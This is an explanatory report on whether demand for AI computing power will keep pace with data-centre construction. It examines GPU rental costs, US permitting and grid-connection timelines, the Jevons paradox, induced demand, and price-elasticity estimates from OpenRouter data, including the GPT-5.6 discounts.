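# Will demand for computing power always find a use, and how far do government permits limit data-centre construction?

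## What computing demand is and how a data centre gets built

A data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that store, process and transmit data. Companies have run them for decades, but since ChatGPT appeared in 2022 many of the largest new ones have been built to house the specialised chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). These chips are used for training, which produces an AI model from large amounts of data, and inference, which runs the trained model to answer requests. The processing capacity for both is called computing power, or compute.

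*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft alone, and much of it goes on AI data centres. Investment on this scale rests on a belief that all the computing power companies build will be used. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported that a sudden excess of supply was testing the assumption of insatiable demand behind the whole build-out. Every data centre also needs a site, a set of permits and a great deal of electricity, and people disagree about which of these holds construction back most.

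### What the chips do and who pays for them

AI companies usually charge customers by the token, which is a word or part of a word that a language model reads or writes. The companies often rent graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip on which Nvidia built its AI business, by the GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. The GPU rental price is the price of one GPU-hour.

Whole sites are usually measured by their electrical power. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, about the output of a large nuclear power plant (Quartz, 2026). *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 0.2 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2023. Two years later it used 1.9 GW, enough to power some 1.5 million average American homes. Nvidia's GB200 chip needs about 2,090 watts, including its share of the servers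 and networking, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). One gigawatt of computing equipment therefore runs roughly 480,000 such chips, which can supply about 4.2 billion GPU-hours a year. The whole site draws more than that gigawatt because it also needs power for cooling.

AI companies use much of this capacity for research and development rather than for inference, the work of answering customers. OpenAI split its compute roughly equally between the two in 2025, and the research share was higher in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that only about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, generating artificial training data and basic research. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute in 2025 and $2.7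 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI drew from press reports.

This split matters for forecasting demand because only inference brings in money directly from customers. Research compute is a bet on future models, and it continues as long as companies can fund it from revenue or investors. An industry joke repeated on the Dwarkesh Podcast is that inference revenue exists to persuade investors to fund bigger training runs.

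The companies that buy AI chips are often not the ones that use them. Hyperscalers, which run very large data centres for themselves and for cloud customers, buy most of them. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little and rent from these firms and from smaller cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates, with a good deal of uncertainty, that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest probably went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, to lesser-known model developers, to people running freely downloadable models, and to work on images, biology and robotics.

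### Three meanings of "finding a use"

The claim that demand will always find a use for computing power can mean at least three things. The weakest is that somebody will use the capacity if it is nearly free. A stronger version is that somebody will pay enough to cover the cost of running it. The strongest of the three is that users will pay enough, for long enough, to give investors their money back with a return.

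Epoch AI modelled a typical American data centre with 1 GW of computing equipment, filled with GB200 systems. The full cost is $8.5 million a year per megawatt, including electricity, staff, repairs, taxes, land, the building and the servers. This figure spreads the purchase costs over the life of the equipment and includes a return on capital. At 2,090 watts a chip, each chip costs about $17,800 a year, or $2.03 an hour. Electricity makes up only about 14 cents of the hourly cost.

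Suppose the chip rents for $1 an hour and has a tenant for every hour of the year. It brings in $8,760, and its electricity costs about $1,240. Once all costs are counted, the owner still loses about $9,000 a year. Switching the chip off would increase the loss, because the purchase money is already spent and most of the rent goes towards the debt. The owner has reason to switch it off only if the price falls close to the running costs. At 10 cents an hour, many students and researchers would rent the chip, but the rent would not cover its electricity.

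Rents in late 2026 were far above this example. SpaceX, which rents out part of its capacity, had just cut its price for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB200, from about $15 to between $10 and $12 an hour, according to *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社. But owners have to recover a chip's cost over years, and the hourly cost depends heavily on how long the equipment lasts. Epoch's model puts the annual cost of the 1 GW site at about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven, or $3.10 and $1.67 per chip-hour. Google, in the results that Fitzgerald quotes, gives its servers a useful life of six years. Whether an owner recovers the cost of a server bought in 2026 therefore depends partly on rents in 2031, when it will compete with newer and more efficient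 machines.

A full data centre is poor evidence of a good investment. Owners keep chips busy at any price above running costs, so one would expect high use in both a healthy market and a badly overbuilt one. Unsold servers are ambiguous too, since a seller may be holding out for a better price. The rental price, compared with the full cost, is better evidence. But the large share of chips that Google or Meta use for their own products has no rental price, so outsiders have to judge the return from company accounts.

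### From a plot of land to a running data centre

The stages below are in their usual order, though much of the work overlaps. The arrangements are those of the United States.

| Stage | Who decides | What can run alongside it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Land | Landowner and developer | Zoning checks, first talks with the utility |
| Zoning approval | City or county | Environmental permits, grid studies |
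| Environmental permits | State agencies, sometimes federal ones | Zoning, grid studies, equipment orders |
| Grid connection agreement | Local utility and grid operator | Permits, financing, design |
| Financing | Lenders, or the hyperscaler itself | Late permitting, equipment orders |
| Construction | Developer and contractors | The utility's work on lines and substations |
| Chips | Cloud company or tenant, and the chip supplier | The last phases of construction |
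| Switching on | Utility, grid operator and site operator | Work on later buildings |

Some hyperscalers develop their own sites. Independent developers typically buy the land through a company set up for that one project, raise the money, build the data centre, and lease it to one or more hyperscalers for many years, according to Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series*. The plots can be huge. Meta and Google have sites of around 900 acres each on former farmland in Nebraska, according to *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026).

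The next step is zoning, the local law on what can be built where. Reed Smith's *Data Centers* (2025) advises developers to check first whether the local ordinance allows a data centre on the site. If it does, the project may count as by-right development, which needs no project-specific vote or hearing. Otherwise the developer must ask the city or county for a rezoning or a special permit. NAIOP, a trade association for property developers, reports that Atlanta now requires a special-use permit for every new data centre. The federal government has little control over zoning. MultiState's *Data Centers* notes that presidential orders have sped up federal reviews but do not override state authority over land use, zoning or utilities.

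Environmental permits cover matters such as air pollution, water and noise. State environmental departments handle most of them, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency handles some. The only available estimates of how long permits take are rough ones from an investment firm. Crucible Capital's *Building a Datacenter Part I* allows 3 to 12 months for zoning, or up to 36 in complex cases, and 6 to 18 months for environmental permits.

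Most data centres have so far bought their power from the local electric utility, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and the Electricity Grid* (2026). The developer files a request, the utility or grid operator studies what the new load would do to the network, and the two sides agree on what to build and when. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor defines "time to power" as the period from that request to the day the utility can deliver the agreed megawatts. It gives a national average of four years, up from 12 to 18 months in 2022. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) estimates four to five years, using the grid connection queue for power plants as the best available proxy for large customers. It also finds that a site with its own solar panels and batteries could be running after 24 months of construction, and that the revenue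 gained by starting earlier outweighs any difference in energy costs.

Lenders come in once a project looks likely to happen. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites that will serve Anthropic, for which project companies borrowed about $15.2 billion before construction began. The developers brought the land, access to power, permits and construction management. Fluidstack, a cloud company, promised rent, and Google agreed to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stopped paying. At one of the sites, Lake Mariner, the lease runs for ten years and the rent starts as each building is handed over. The lenders there rely on a signed promise of rent, so if computing becomes cheap, the tenant and Google, as its backer, take the first losses.

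Building the shell takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets, Electrical Contractor reports, though some companies go much faster. Quartz mentions a 12-month target for xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis to reach a gigawatt. Major electrical and mechanical components take 25 to 55 weeks to arrive, and a missed delivery can delay the opening by six months, according to Building Design+Construction's *What really drives data center construction*. The chips come last. Anthropic's are financed by a separate loan, which the lenders pay out in about 16 instalments as the equipment arrives. CoreWeave, another cloud company, said in May 2025 that it took about three months to start earning income from hardware after delivery, and later that year it said it took only weeks.

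Before the site can draw full power, its operator and the grid operator test the connection together. Problems at this stage can be expensive. Transformers and power lines take longer to build than data centres, and *From Grid to Chip* (2026) notes cases of finished data centres that could not be connected.

The stages of building a data centre overlap, so adding up their durations overstates the total time. A project might need 12 months for zoning, then 24 months for construction, and 48 months for a grid connection that the utility starts work on from the first day. The building would be finished after 36 months but have no power for another year, so a further six months of zoning would not delay the opening. If the same project had its own power plant, ready at the same time as the building, it could open in month 36, and the extra six months of zoning would push the opening to month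 42. The effect of a slow permit therefore depends on what else is holding up the project, and it grows as companies find ways to get power without waiting for a grid connection.

Permits and power also overlap more than the table suggests. Electrical Contractor's definition of time to power includes the wait for regulatory approval of the utility's own lines and substations.

### Refused, delayed or never proposed

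Local opposition can stop a data centre in several ways. A refusal is the easiest to see, because there is a vote, a date and usually a known number of megawatts. *The Rack Report* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Perkins Coie, records that city councils in Arizona have unanimously rejected major proposals. The developer may still build the same capacity in the next county, so a refusal does not necessarily reduce total computing power.

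Delay is harder to measure. The most formal kind is a moratorium, a temporary legal halt to new applications, permits or connections. Monterey Park in California adopted one for 45 days, and Chatham County in North Carolina adopted one for a year. Perkins Coie calls moratoriums "time-outs" rather than outright bans, but warns developers that the rules may change while an application is under way. A delay may not set a project back at all, as in the example of the project waiting for its grid connection, or it may last until the tenant or the lender gives up. The newsletter refers to resistance "blocking or delaying" billions of dollars' worth of projects. Because that total combines the two, it doesn't show how much capacity has been permanently lost.

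Strict local rules can also deter developers from proposing a site at all. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, suggests that developers consider zoning difficulties earlier in their search for a site, and Nixon Peabody (2026) lists community acceptance alongside access to power among the things a project now requires. A developer who follows this advice will rule out some places before filing anything. Those projects never come to a vote, and no count of blocked data centres includes them. They may be the largest effect of strict local rules, or a trivial one if good sites elsewhere are plentiful. Researchers can only measure this effect indirectly, by comparing where companies build with where they could have built.

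## When cheaper computing leads to more spending on it

How much a refused or abandoned data centre matters depends on what customers would have paid for its computing power. Computing has become cheaper throughout its history. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of a given amount of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. When a price falls that fast, sellers maintain their revenue only if customers buy far more.

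Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand: the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Hull and Sattath (2026), in *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use*, give the standard formula:

ε = −(P / Q) × (dQ / dP)

Here P is the price, Q is the quantity bought, and dQ / dP is the rate at which quantity changes with price. Quantity rises when price falls, so the minus sign makes the elasticity positive. Total spending is P × Q. If the price falls by 1 percent, the quantity rises by ε percent and spending changes by about ε − 1 percent. Spending therefore grows only if the elasticity is above 1.

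The same condition applies when computing becomes more efficient. Suppose better software doubles the number of questions a chip can answer in an hour, while the price of an hour on the chip stays the same. The price of an answer halves. With a constant elasticity ε, customers want 2^ε times as many answers. Each answer needs half as much computing, so total computing changes by a factor of 2^ε ÷ 2, or 2^(ε − 1).

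| Elasticity | Answers bought | Computing used, and spending on it | Part of the expected saving lost to extra use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 0.71 times | 41% |
| 1 | 2 times | 1 time (no change) | 100% |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | 1.41 times | 183% |

The last column shows the rebound effect, which is the share of the expected saving that extra demand cancels. Doubling efficiency would halve the computing needed if customers asked for no more answers than before. At an elasticity of 0.5 they ask for more, so the saving is 29 percent instead of 50. Above an elasticity of 1, the rebound exceeds 100 percent and total computing use rises, which is known as the Jevons paradox.

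If chips become cheaper while the software stays the same, halving their price still multiplies spending by 2^(ε − 1), but it multiplies the amount of computing used by 2^ε, which is an increase at any elasticity above zero. People will therefore nearly always use more computing when chips get cheaper, but this brings in more money, which investors need, only if the elasticity is above 1.

### Coal, and energy since

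The paradox is named after the British economist William Stanley Jevons. When he wrote *The Coal Question* in 1865, many people expected better engines and furnaces to make Britain's coal last longer. Jevons thought it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to equate economical use of fuel with lower consumption. In his main example, a blast furnace comes to need less coal for each ton of iron. Profits rise and attract new capital, the price of iron falls, and customers buy more of it. Eventually the additional furnaces burn more coal than the improvement saved. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they used per ton of iron by more than two-thirds, but their total coal use had grown tenfold, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold.

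Efficiency can also create a market where there was none. Thomas Savery's early steam engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to run, so it added almost nothing to coal consumption. Later engineers made the engine ten or fifteen times as efficient in less than a century, and it spread to mines, waterworks and factories.

Jevons made an exception for household fires, which burned about a third of Britain's coal. He thought most of the coal saved there would go unburned, because a family wants only so much warmth, whereas manufacturers kept finding new uses for cheap iron. Much of the present argument about AI is over whether demand for it is more like demand for warmth or demand for iron.

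Studies of energy use since then have mostly found smaller rebounds. In *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy*, Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner (2015) give the example of an air conditioner that uses 100 kilowatt-hours a year. A more efficient model should save 10, but if the owner and the wider market respond by using 1 more, the rebound is 10 percent. They found little support for "backfire", a rebound above 100 percent. They also warned that effects on innovation and growth across the whole economy, which were central to Jevons's case, are poorly understood. In *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects*, Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues (2021) concluded that these wider effects may cancel more than half of the expected savings, a large rebound but still short of backfire.

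None of this determines the figure for computing. In its essay, Epoch AI points out that the effect of greater efficiency varies by market, even among familiar resources. More efficient use of water has often raised total consumption, while more efficient cars have mostly just cut fuel costs.

### Cheaper or better

Elasticity describes a move along a demand curve, where only the price changes and the product and its possible uses stay the same. A better model or a new use shifts the whole curve, so that customers want more at every price. AI companies usually lower prices and improve the product at the same time, since a new model may handle old tasks at lower cost and also manage tasks that its predecessor could not. This makes the two effects hard to separate. Gillingham and colleagues describe the same difficulty with appliances. If an efficient air conditioner is also smaller, it fits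 more windows, and people may use it more for reasons unrelated to its efficiency.

If the price of an AI service halves and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, spending rises by 41 percent, provided nothing else changes. Spending can rise by the same amount with an elasticity of only 0.5 if better models double the amount customers want at every price. The lower price alone would cut spending to 71 percent of its old level, and the doubling brings it to 141 percent. An outsider who sees only total spending can't tell the two cases apart. If the models then stop improving, further price cuts will keep raising spending in the first case but reduce it in the second.

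Much of the evidence for a Jevons paradox doesn't separate the effect of cheaper use from other causes of growth. Scottish iron output, for example, grew during decades when Britain was also building its railways. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, cites Meta's finding that its electricity demand for AI kept rising despite large efficiency gains, because the gains encouraged new uses. That is consistent with a rebound above 100 percent, but a company total doesn't show how many of the new uses would have come anyway. Researchers have to isolate the effect of price, and Hull and Sattath list estimates of the price elasticity of demand for cloud computing that are both above and below 1.

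### Roads that fill up

People who expect all computing power to find a use sometimes compare it to a highway, where new capacity can create traffic that would not otherwise exist. Transport researchers call this induced demand. *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011) provides the best-known measurement of it, using data on 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003.

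Planners may build roads where they expect more cars, or where a declining city needs help, so a simple comparison of roads and traffic would give a misleading estimate of how much driving new roads cause. Duranton and Turner therefore used three old maps to predict where highways run today: a 1947 plan for the interstate highways, the railway network of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. The people who chose these routes could hardly have foreseen the traffic of the 1980s. Using only the differences in road length that the maps predict, the two economists found that 10 percent more interstate lane-kilometres led to 10.3 percent more driving on interstates. Trucks and other commercial traffic accounted for 19 to 29 percent of the increase, local households for 9 to 39 percent, and new residents for 5 to 21 percent. Traffic diverted from other roads made up at most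 10 percent. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion* reports a nearly identical result for Japan.

This elasticity of 1.03 relates traffic to road length, not to price. What drivers give up to make a trip is largely time. A new lane makes trips faster, which draws more drivers onto the road until it is almost as slow as before. This can only happen if a small saving in time leads to a lot of extra driving, and in the 2009 version of the paper, Duranton and Turner found that demand for driving across a city was very elastic.

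The comparison with computing is limited because a free highway can fill with traffic without repaying its cost. A data-centre owner sells chip-hours or tokens, and may have to cut the price to fill extra capacity, perhaps below the full cost of the equipment. The road study therefore supports the weakest meaning of "finding a use", that somebody will take capacity that is nearly free, but provides little evidence about investors' returns.

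Highways and computing also differ in scale and timing. Interstate lane-kilometres in the average metropolitan area grew by about 6 percent a decade, whereas OpenAI's computing capacity grew more than ninefold in two years. Some of the new traffic on highways also takes a long time to appear. According to earlier work by the same two economists, a 10 percent larger road network raises a city's population by 1.3 percent after ten years and 2 percent after twenty. Highways are still usable after that long, but chips would be obsolete.

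Free chatbots and flat monthly subscriptions are more like roads. An extra request costs the user nothing, so slow replies and usage caps limit how much people use them, much as traffic jams limit driving.

### Why spending might keep growing

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained a model with about a tenth of the computing power used for comparable ones. In an essay responding to this, Epoch AI predicts, for two reasons, that AI companies will need more chips as a result, although many commentators concluded that they would need fewer.

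One reason spending can rise is the performance effect. With a better training method, a company can expect a better model from a given amount of computing, including from the largest training run it can afford, and this makes very large runs more attractive. Some efficiency gains lack this effect. Distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, mainly helps more companies match the performance that others have already reached.

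The other is the substitution effect. As AI services become cheaper and better, businesses can use them in place of other inputs, above all human labour. The size of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace one thing with another when their relative prices change. When the price of AI falls, its share of total spending rises if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

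The essay cites as evidence that the computing needed to train a language model to a given standard had been falling by a factor of about three each year, while spending on AI computing had grown more than a thousandfold. This refutes the idea that efficiency must reduce spending. It doesn't show how much of the growth came from efficiency, since the models were also gaining new abilities and investors were paying for much of the expansion ahead of revenue. APNIC's *The Jevons Paradox and Internet centrality* (2025), a post on the blog of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, offers a less flattering explanation. Its author suspects that the largest technology companies are building mainly to occupy the market before rivals can, and that they set prices too low for any newcomer to match. If so, sales at those prices overstate how much customers would buy if prices covered the full cost.

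The essay's long-run forecast therefore relies on AI replacing workers. Workers' pay makes up about 60 percent of American GDP, and spending on all computing hardware about 0.6 percent. If AI could do every job, employers would have reason to move their wage budgets to computing, whose share of GDP could then rise about 100-fold. The increase in dollars could be even greater, because the economy would also be growing.

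The 100-fold figure is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. An employer will not pay an AI provider a full salary if a competitor offers the same work for a hundredth of it. At that price, all the work people now do for pay would cost 0.6 percent of GDP, no more than the hardware share the essay starts from. Spending would reach the upper limit only if computing power stayed scarce enough to sell for something like a human wage, or if there were demand for about a hundred times as much work.

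Wiesner, O'Neill and colleagues argue in *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) that there is no natural saturation point in the demand for computing from reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier uses of computing, they argue, eventually ran into the limits of the market or of human attention. Reasoning models can use extra computing for longer chains of thought, exploring alternatives and correcting their own mistakes. They can also generate their own training material, so the supply of human writing no longer limits them. The paper concludes that even a thousandfold gain in software efficiency would probably go into deeper reasoning and wider deployment.

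The history in the paper does not fit this contrast well. Between 2010 and 2018, the computing output of the world's data centres rose by 550 percent, while their electricity use rose by only about 6 percent. Demand for computing was far from saturated. Electricity use stayed almost flat because the machines became more efficient about as fast as demand grew.

A model's capacity to use more computing also doesn't determine how much customers will pay for it. Suppose every tenfold increase in computing makes an answer worth one dollar more to the customer. The value of an additional unit of computing is then about 43 cents divided by the number of units already used. The customer stops adding units when this value equals the price per unit, so they spend about 43 cents on the answer whatever the price. If the price halves, the customer uses twice as much computing and still pays 43 cents.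 Demand in this example never saturates, but its elasticity is exactly 1, so spending per answer doesn't grow. Revenue rises only if customers ask more questions or come to value better answers more highly. The outlook is better for sellers where extra computing turns failure into success, as with a mathematical proof or a program that has to run.

### Why it might level off

Computing is often a small part of the cost of a finished piece of work. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, examines this for machine evaluation, the use of AI to check, score or rank things. Hill was responding to a model that TypeSafe AI, its maker, named after Jevons because it believed cheaper machine intelligence would unlock many new uses. Hill agrees this could happen. A firm that checks a tenth of its transactions might check them all, or judge each proposal on twenty criteria instead of three. But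 the price that matters is the total cost of a usable result, which includes the work people still have to do to assemble the evidence, connect the systems, review the exceptions and correct the errors.

Suppose a piece of work costs $10, of which $1 pays for computing and $9 for staff who prepare and review it. If the price of computing halves, the total falls by 5 percent, to $9.50. Even if demand for the finished work has an elasticity of 2, customers buy only about 11 percent more of it, and spending on computing falls by about 45 percent. If AI also did the staff's work, so that computing made up the whole cost, the same price cut would double spending on computing.

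Laws can keep the staff costs in place even when the technology improves. Hill lists legal and professional limits on automation, and a lack of trust in the machine's output, among the conditions that could prevent a rebound. A rule requiring a qualified person to approve each decision, for example, would hold back demand for computing however cheap the model became.

The supply of valuable tasks may run short too. The firm in Hill's example can increase its checks tenfold before it is checking every transaction. It could then check each one repeatedly, but each extra check would add less. Hill cites a study of nine leading models acting as judges, whose combined verdicts carried about as much information as two independent votes. Epoch AI's essay describes how demand for chatbots could level off in a similar way. A second mobile phone is of little use to someone who already has one, and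 computing's share of American GDP shrank after 2000. If nearly everyone already had a good assistant for routine tasks, a method that halved the computing it needed would mostly reduce the total amount of computing used.

Lost wages are a more speculative limit. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) warn in *Position* that high unemployment caused by automation would reduce consumption, and businesses with fewer customers would have less reason to buy computing. They cite Britain between about 1790 and 1830, when real wages stagnated while output per worker rose quickly. Production kept growing in that period, so it is better evidence for their concern about workers than for a fall in demand for machines. Income that no longer goes to employees goes to the owners of businesses and equipment, who may spend it or invest it in more data centres, so demand for computing would fall only if they spent and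 invested too little.

According to Epoch AI's essay, the dispute depends on whether the present kind of AI is close to the limit of the economic value it can create. The case for growth depends on AI continuing to take over paid work, including the preparation and checking that people now do around it. Demand could saturate even if progress continued, provided new uses arrived too slowly to make up for falling prices. If the price of AI services fell threefold a year, as fast as the essay's estimate for training, and the elasticity were 0.5, spending would drop by 42 percent a year unless better models and new uses increased demand. To keep spending level, they would have to raise the amount customers want at every price by 73 percent a year. With an elasticity of 1.5, the price cuts alone would raise spending by 73 percent a year.

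## What price data show about demand for computing

Economists began publishing estimates of the price elasticity of demand for AI models in 2025. Nearly all of these estimates concern tokens sold through an application programming interface (API), which lets a company's own software send requests to a model. API prices are public, and some marketplaces also publish the quantities sold. No comparable public data exist for flat-rate chat subscriptions or for the computing that AI companies use in their own research.

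### How far prices have fallen

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software developers a single connection to hundreds of models from competing sellers. They grouped models by their scores on an index of eight ability tests and tracked the lowest price in each group. For models about as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, the lowest price fell by a factor of about 1,000 in two years, or by half about every ten weeks.

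*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) compares list prices without holding ability fixed. GPT-3 cost $60 per million input tokens in June 2020, and Google's far more capable Gemini 2.0 Flash cost 10 cents in February 2025, a 600-fold difference. Du also estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years among the cheapest models and every 1.55 years in the middle of the range, with almost no trend among the most expensive, or flagship, models. The flagship result is partly due to the method, which counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so flagship prices can't fall below $5 however cheap the same ability becomes.

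Customers moved to better models as these came out, so few saw their bills fall a thousandfold. Throughout 2025, OpenRouter's customers paid an average of around $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. But the effective price for American businesses fell 41 percent between March and September 2026, from $1.15 per million tokens to $0.68, according to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, which draws on the company's spending data. In Roytburg's *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (2026), Ramp's chief economist said that AI companies were cutting prices and that customers were also trading down to simpler models.

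Tokens are an imperfect unit because models need different numbers of them for the same task. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) notes that newer reasoning models use far more tokens on long tasks. Cost per task avoids this problem, but the figures usually come from the companies selling the models. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) puts the cost of a task on the company's cheapest new model at about 6 percent of what a similarly capable model cost a year earlier.

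When prices fall this much, small differences in elasticity have a large effect on spending. If demand for GPT-4-level work had a constant elasticity of 1.1, a thousandfold fall in price would double spending on it. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending would fall by 97 percent.

Du attributes practically all of the fall in token costs to better software and model design, and almost none to better chips. The estimate is a residual, so it also includes the effects of anything Du didn't measure. But if it is roughly right, tokens have become cheaper mostly through greater efficiency, so the lower cost raises total computing use only if the elasticity is above 1.

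### Sellers of the same model

Demirer and colleagues compared prices and use among companies that sell the same model. A simple comparison across models would be misleading, because the best models tend to be both expensive and popular. Developers of open models publish them for others to run, so anyone with enough chips can download one and sell access to it. By late 2025, 14 open models on OpenRouter had at least ten sellers each, often at very different prices.

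The data consist of 32,539 observations, each covering one seller's price and token sales for one model on one day. The economists estimated the elasticity three times, with a stricter comparison each time. All three estimates control for the seller's speed, the delay before a reply starts, and how much text the model can take in at once.

| What the estimate compares | Elasticity | Standard error |
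| --- | --- | --- |
| All sellers of all models on the same day | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| As above, after removing lasting differences between models | 1.08 | 0.19 |
| Each seller's departures from its own usual level, against other sellers of the same model that day | 1.11 | 0.22 |

The first estimate is too low because it treats a good, expensive model and a poor, cheap one as the same product. The second corrects this, but a cheap seller might also be better in ways the data don't record. The third also corrects for such advantages, if they last. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so even this elasticity is not clearly above 1.

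Demirer and colleagues nevertheless read the elasticity of 1.11 as evidence against a Jevons paradox in the short run, because a seller who cuts prices also takes customers from rivals. Suppose two companies each sell 100 million tokens a day of the same model. One cuts its price by 10 percent and sells 11 million more, taking 8 million of those sales from its rival. Total sales rise by 1.5 percent, while the average price falls by about 5 percent. The elasticity is 1.1 for the seller but only 0.3 for the model as a whole. It is lower still for all AI models together if some of the other 3 million tokens replaced use of a different model.

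This reasoning is sound if 1.11 accurately measures how buyers respond to one seller's price, but there is some reason to doubt that it does. The sellers offer technically identical models, so customers should switch readily. A company facing an elasticity of 1.11 would maximise its profit by charging ten times what an extra token costs to produce, which is hard to believe in such a crowded market. Many customers probably don't react to a price change within days. The elasticity over a few months could therefore be well above 1.11, in which case the estimate would no longer show that the elasticity of total demand is below 1.

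Other problems could bias the estimate in either direction. A seller short of capacity may raise its price because demand is high, which would make buyers look less sensitive to price than they are. But many customers let OpenRouter's software choose the seller, partly on price, so some of the measured response comes from that software. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of price on demand from the effect of demand on price.

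The researchers do not settle how price cuts affect demand in the long run. A firm may need months to decide whether to use AI and to reorganise its work around it, so a price cut might have little effect within a week and a large one over a year. They consider the enormous growth in token use consistent with such a delayed effect, although better models would also have raised use.

Their data on new models offer a little more support. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then one of the best models, its use rose by almost as many tokens as its predecessor's fell. Gemini 2.0 Flash was cheap and fast but not among the best, and it seemed to add to total use without displacing much use of other models. These are case studies of the weeks around a launch, with no comparison group, and most launches had no visible effect on the overall trend.

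Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version with the same main title in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. Its abstract repeats the thousandfold price fall but gives no elasticity, so it does not update the preliminary figures of 2025. According to a passage of the article quoted in the German-language newsletter *KI ist anders*, the applications that turn models into usable products "remain in their infancy" in most industries. If so, much of the long-run response to cheaper tokens has yet to happen.

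### A second estimate from the same marketplace

*Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a New York University thesis, uses weekly data from August 2025 to February 2026 and includes closed models, which only their developers and a few partners sell. Most models keep their launch price for life, so there is almost no price variation from which to estimate how demand responds. Lisk therefore grouped each company's models into up to three products (flagship, balanced and value), whose average prices do change, and estimated an elasticity of 0.78.

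Lisk's elasticity estimate of 0.78 depends heavily on the assumed size of the market. The method requires a number for the potential customers who use none of the models, which nobody can observe directly. The estimate assumes a market twice as large as actual use. If the market is only one and a half times as large, the elasticity rises above 1, to 1.10.

The assumption also prevents the thesis from measuring total demand. Weekly use on OpenRouter tripled during the period. Because Lisk sets the market at a fixed multiple of use, the assumed market triples too, and the model can't attribute any of that growth to lower prices. It can still measure how customers divide their use among products. They switch about 15 times more readily between two open models, or between two closed ones, than between an open model and a closed one.

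### The GPT-5.6 discounts

Sellers rarely change the price of a closed model by much, so the summer of 2026 provided an unusual test of demand. OpenAI released three versions of GPT-5.6 on 9 July: Sol, the most capable; Terra, the mid-range version; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest. From 27 July to 14 August, Terra and Luna were half price on OpenRouter. On 30 July OpenAI also cut its list prices, by 80 percent for Luna and 20 percent for Terra. It attributed the cuts to more efficient systems, while Axios also mentioned pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Together, the two reductions put Luna's price on OpenRouter 90 percent below its launch price and Terra's 60 percent below. Sol stayed at its list price until 17 August, so it can serve as a comparison.

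OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports how average daily use changed from the pre-discount period of 8 to 26 July. The last two columns below are calculated from its figures.

| Model | Price per million input tokens | Daily use | Spending | Implied elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terra | $2.50 to $1.00 | 5.6 times | 2.2 times | 1.9 |
| Luna | $1.00 to $0.10 | 13.8 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 |
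| Sol | unchanged | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | none |

For Terra, the change in spending is the 5.6-fold rise in use multiplied by the price ratio of 0.4. The elasticity is the power to which the old price divided by the new price must be raised to give the rise in use. For Terra, 2.5 to the power of 1.88 is 5.6, and for Luna, 10 to the power of 1.14 is 13.8. Both columns are slight underestimates because the discount was only 50 percent during the first three of the 19 days. Adjusting for the growth in Sol's use lowers Terra's elasticity to about 1.8 and barely changes Luna's.

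Both discounts appear to have raised spending, as a Jevons paradox would require, but the increase could have other causes. Terra and Luna were less than three weeks old when the discounts began, and new models often gain users for a while at any price. The two models also accounted for only 0.7 percent of OpenRouter's tokens, so a few large customers could have multiplied their use. Sol was equally new and grew little, which is some evidence that newness did not cause the increase, though a flagship model like Sol may attract customers with different habits.

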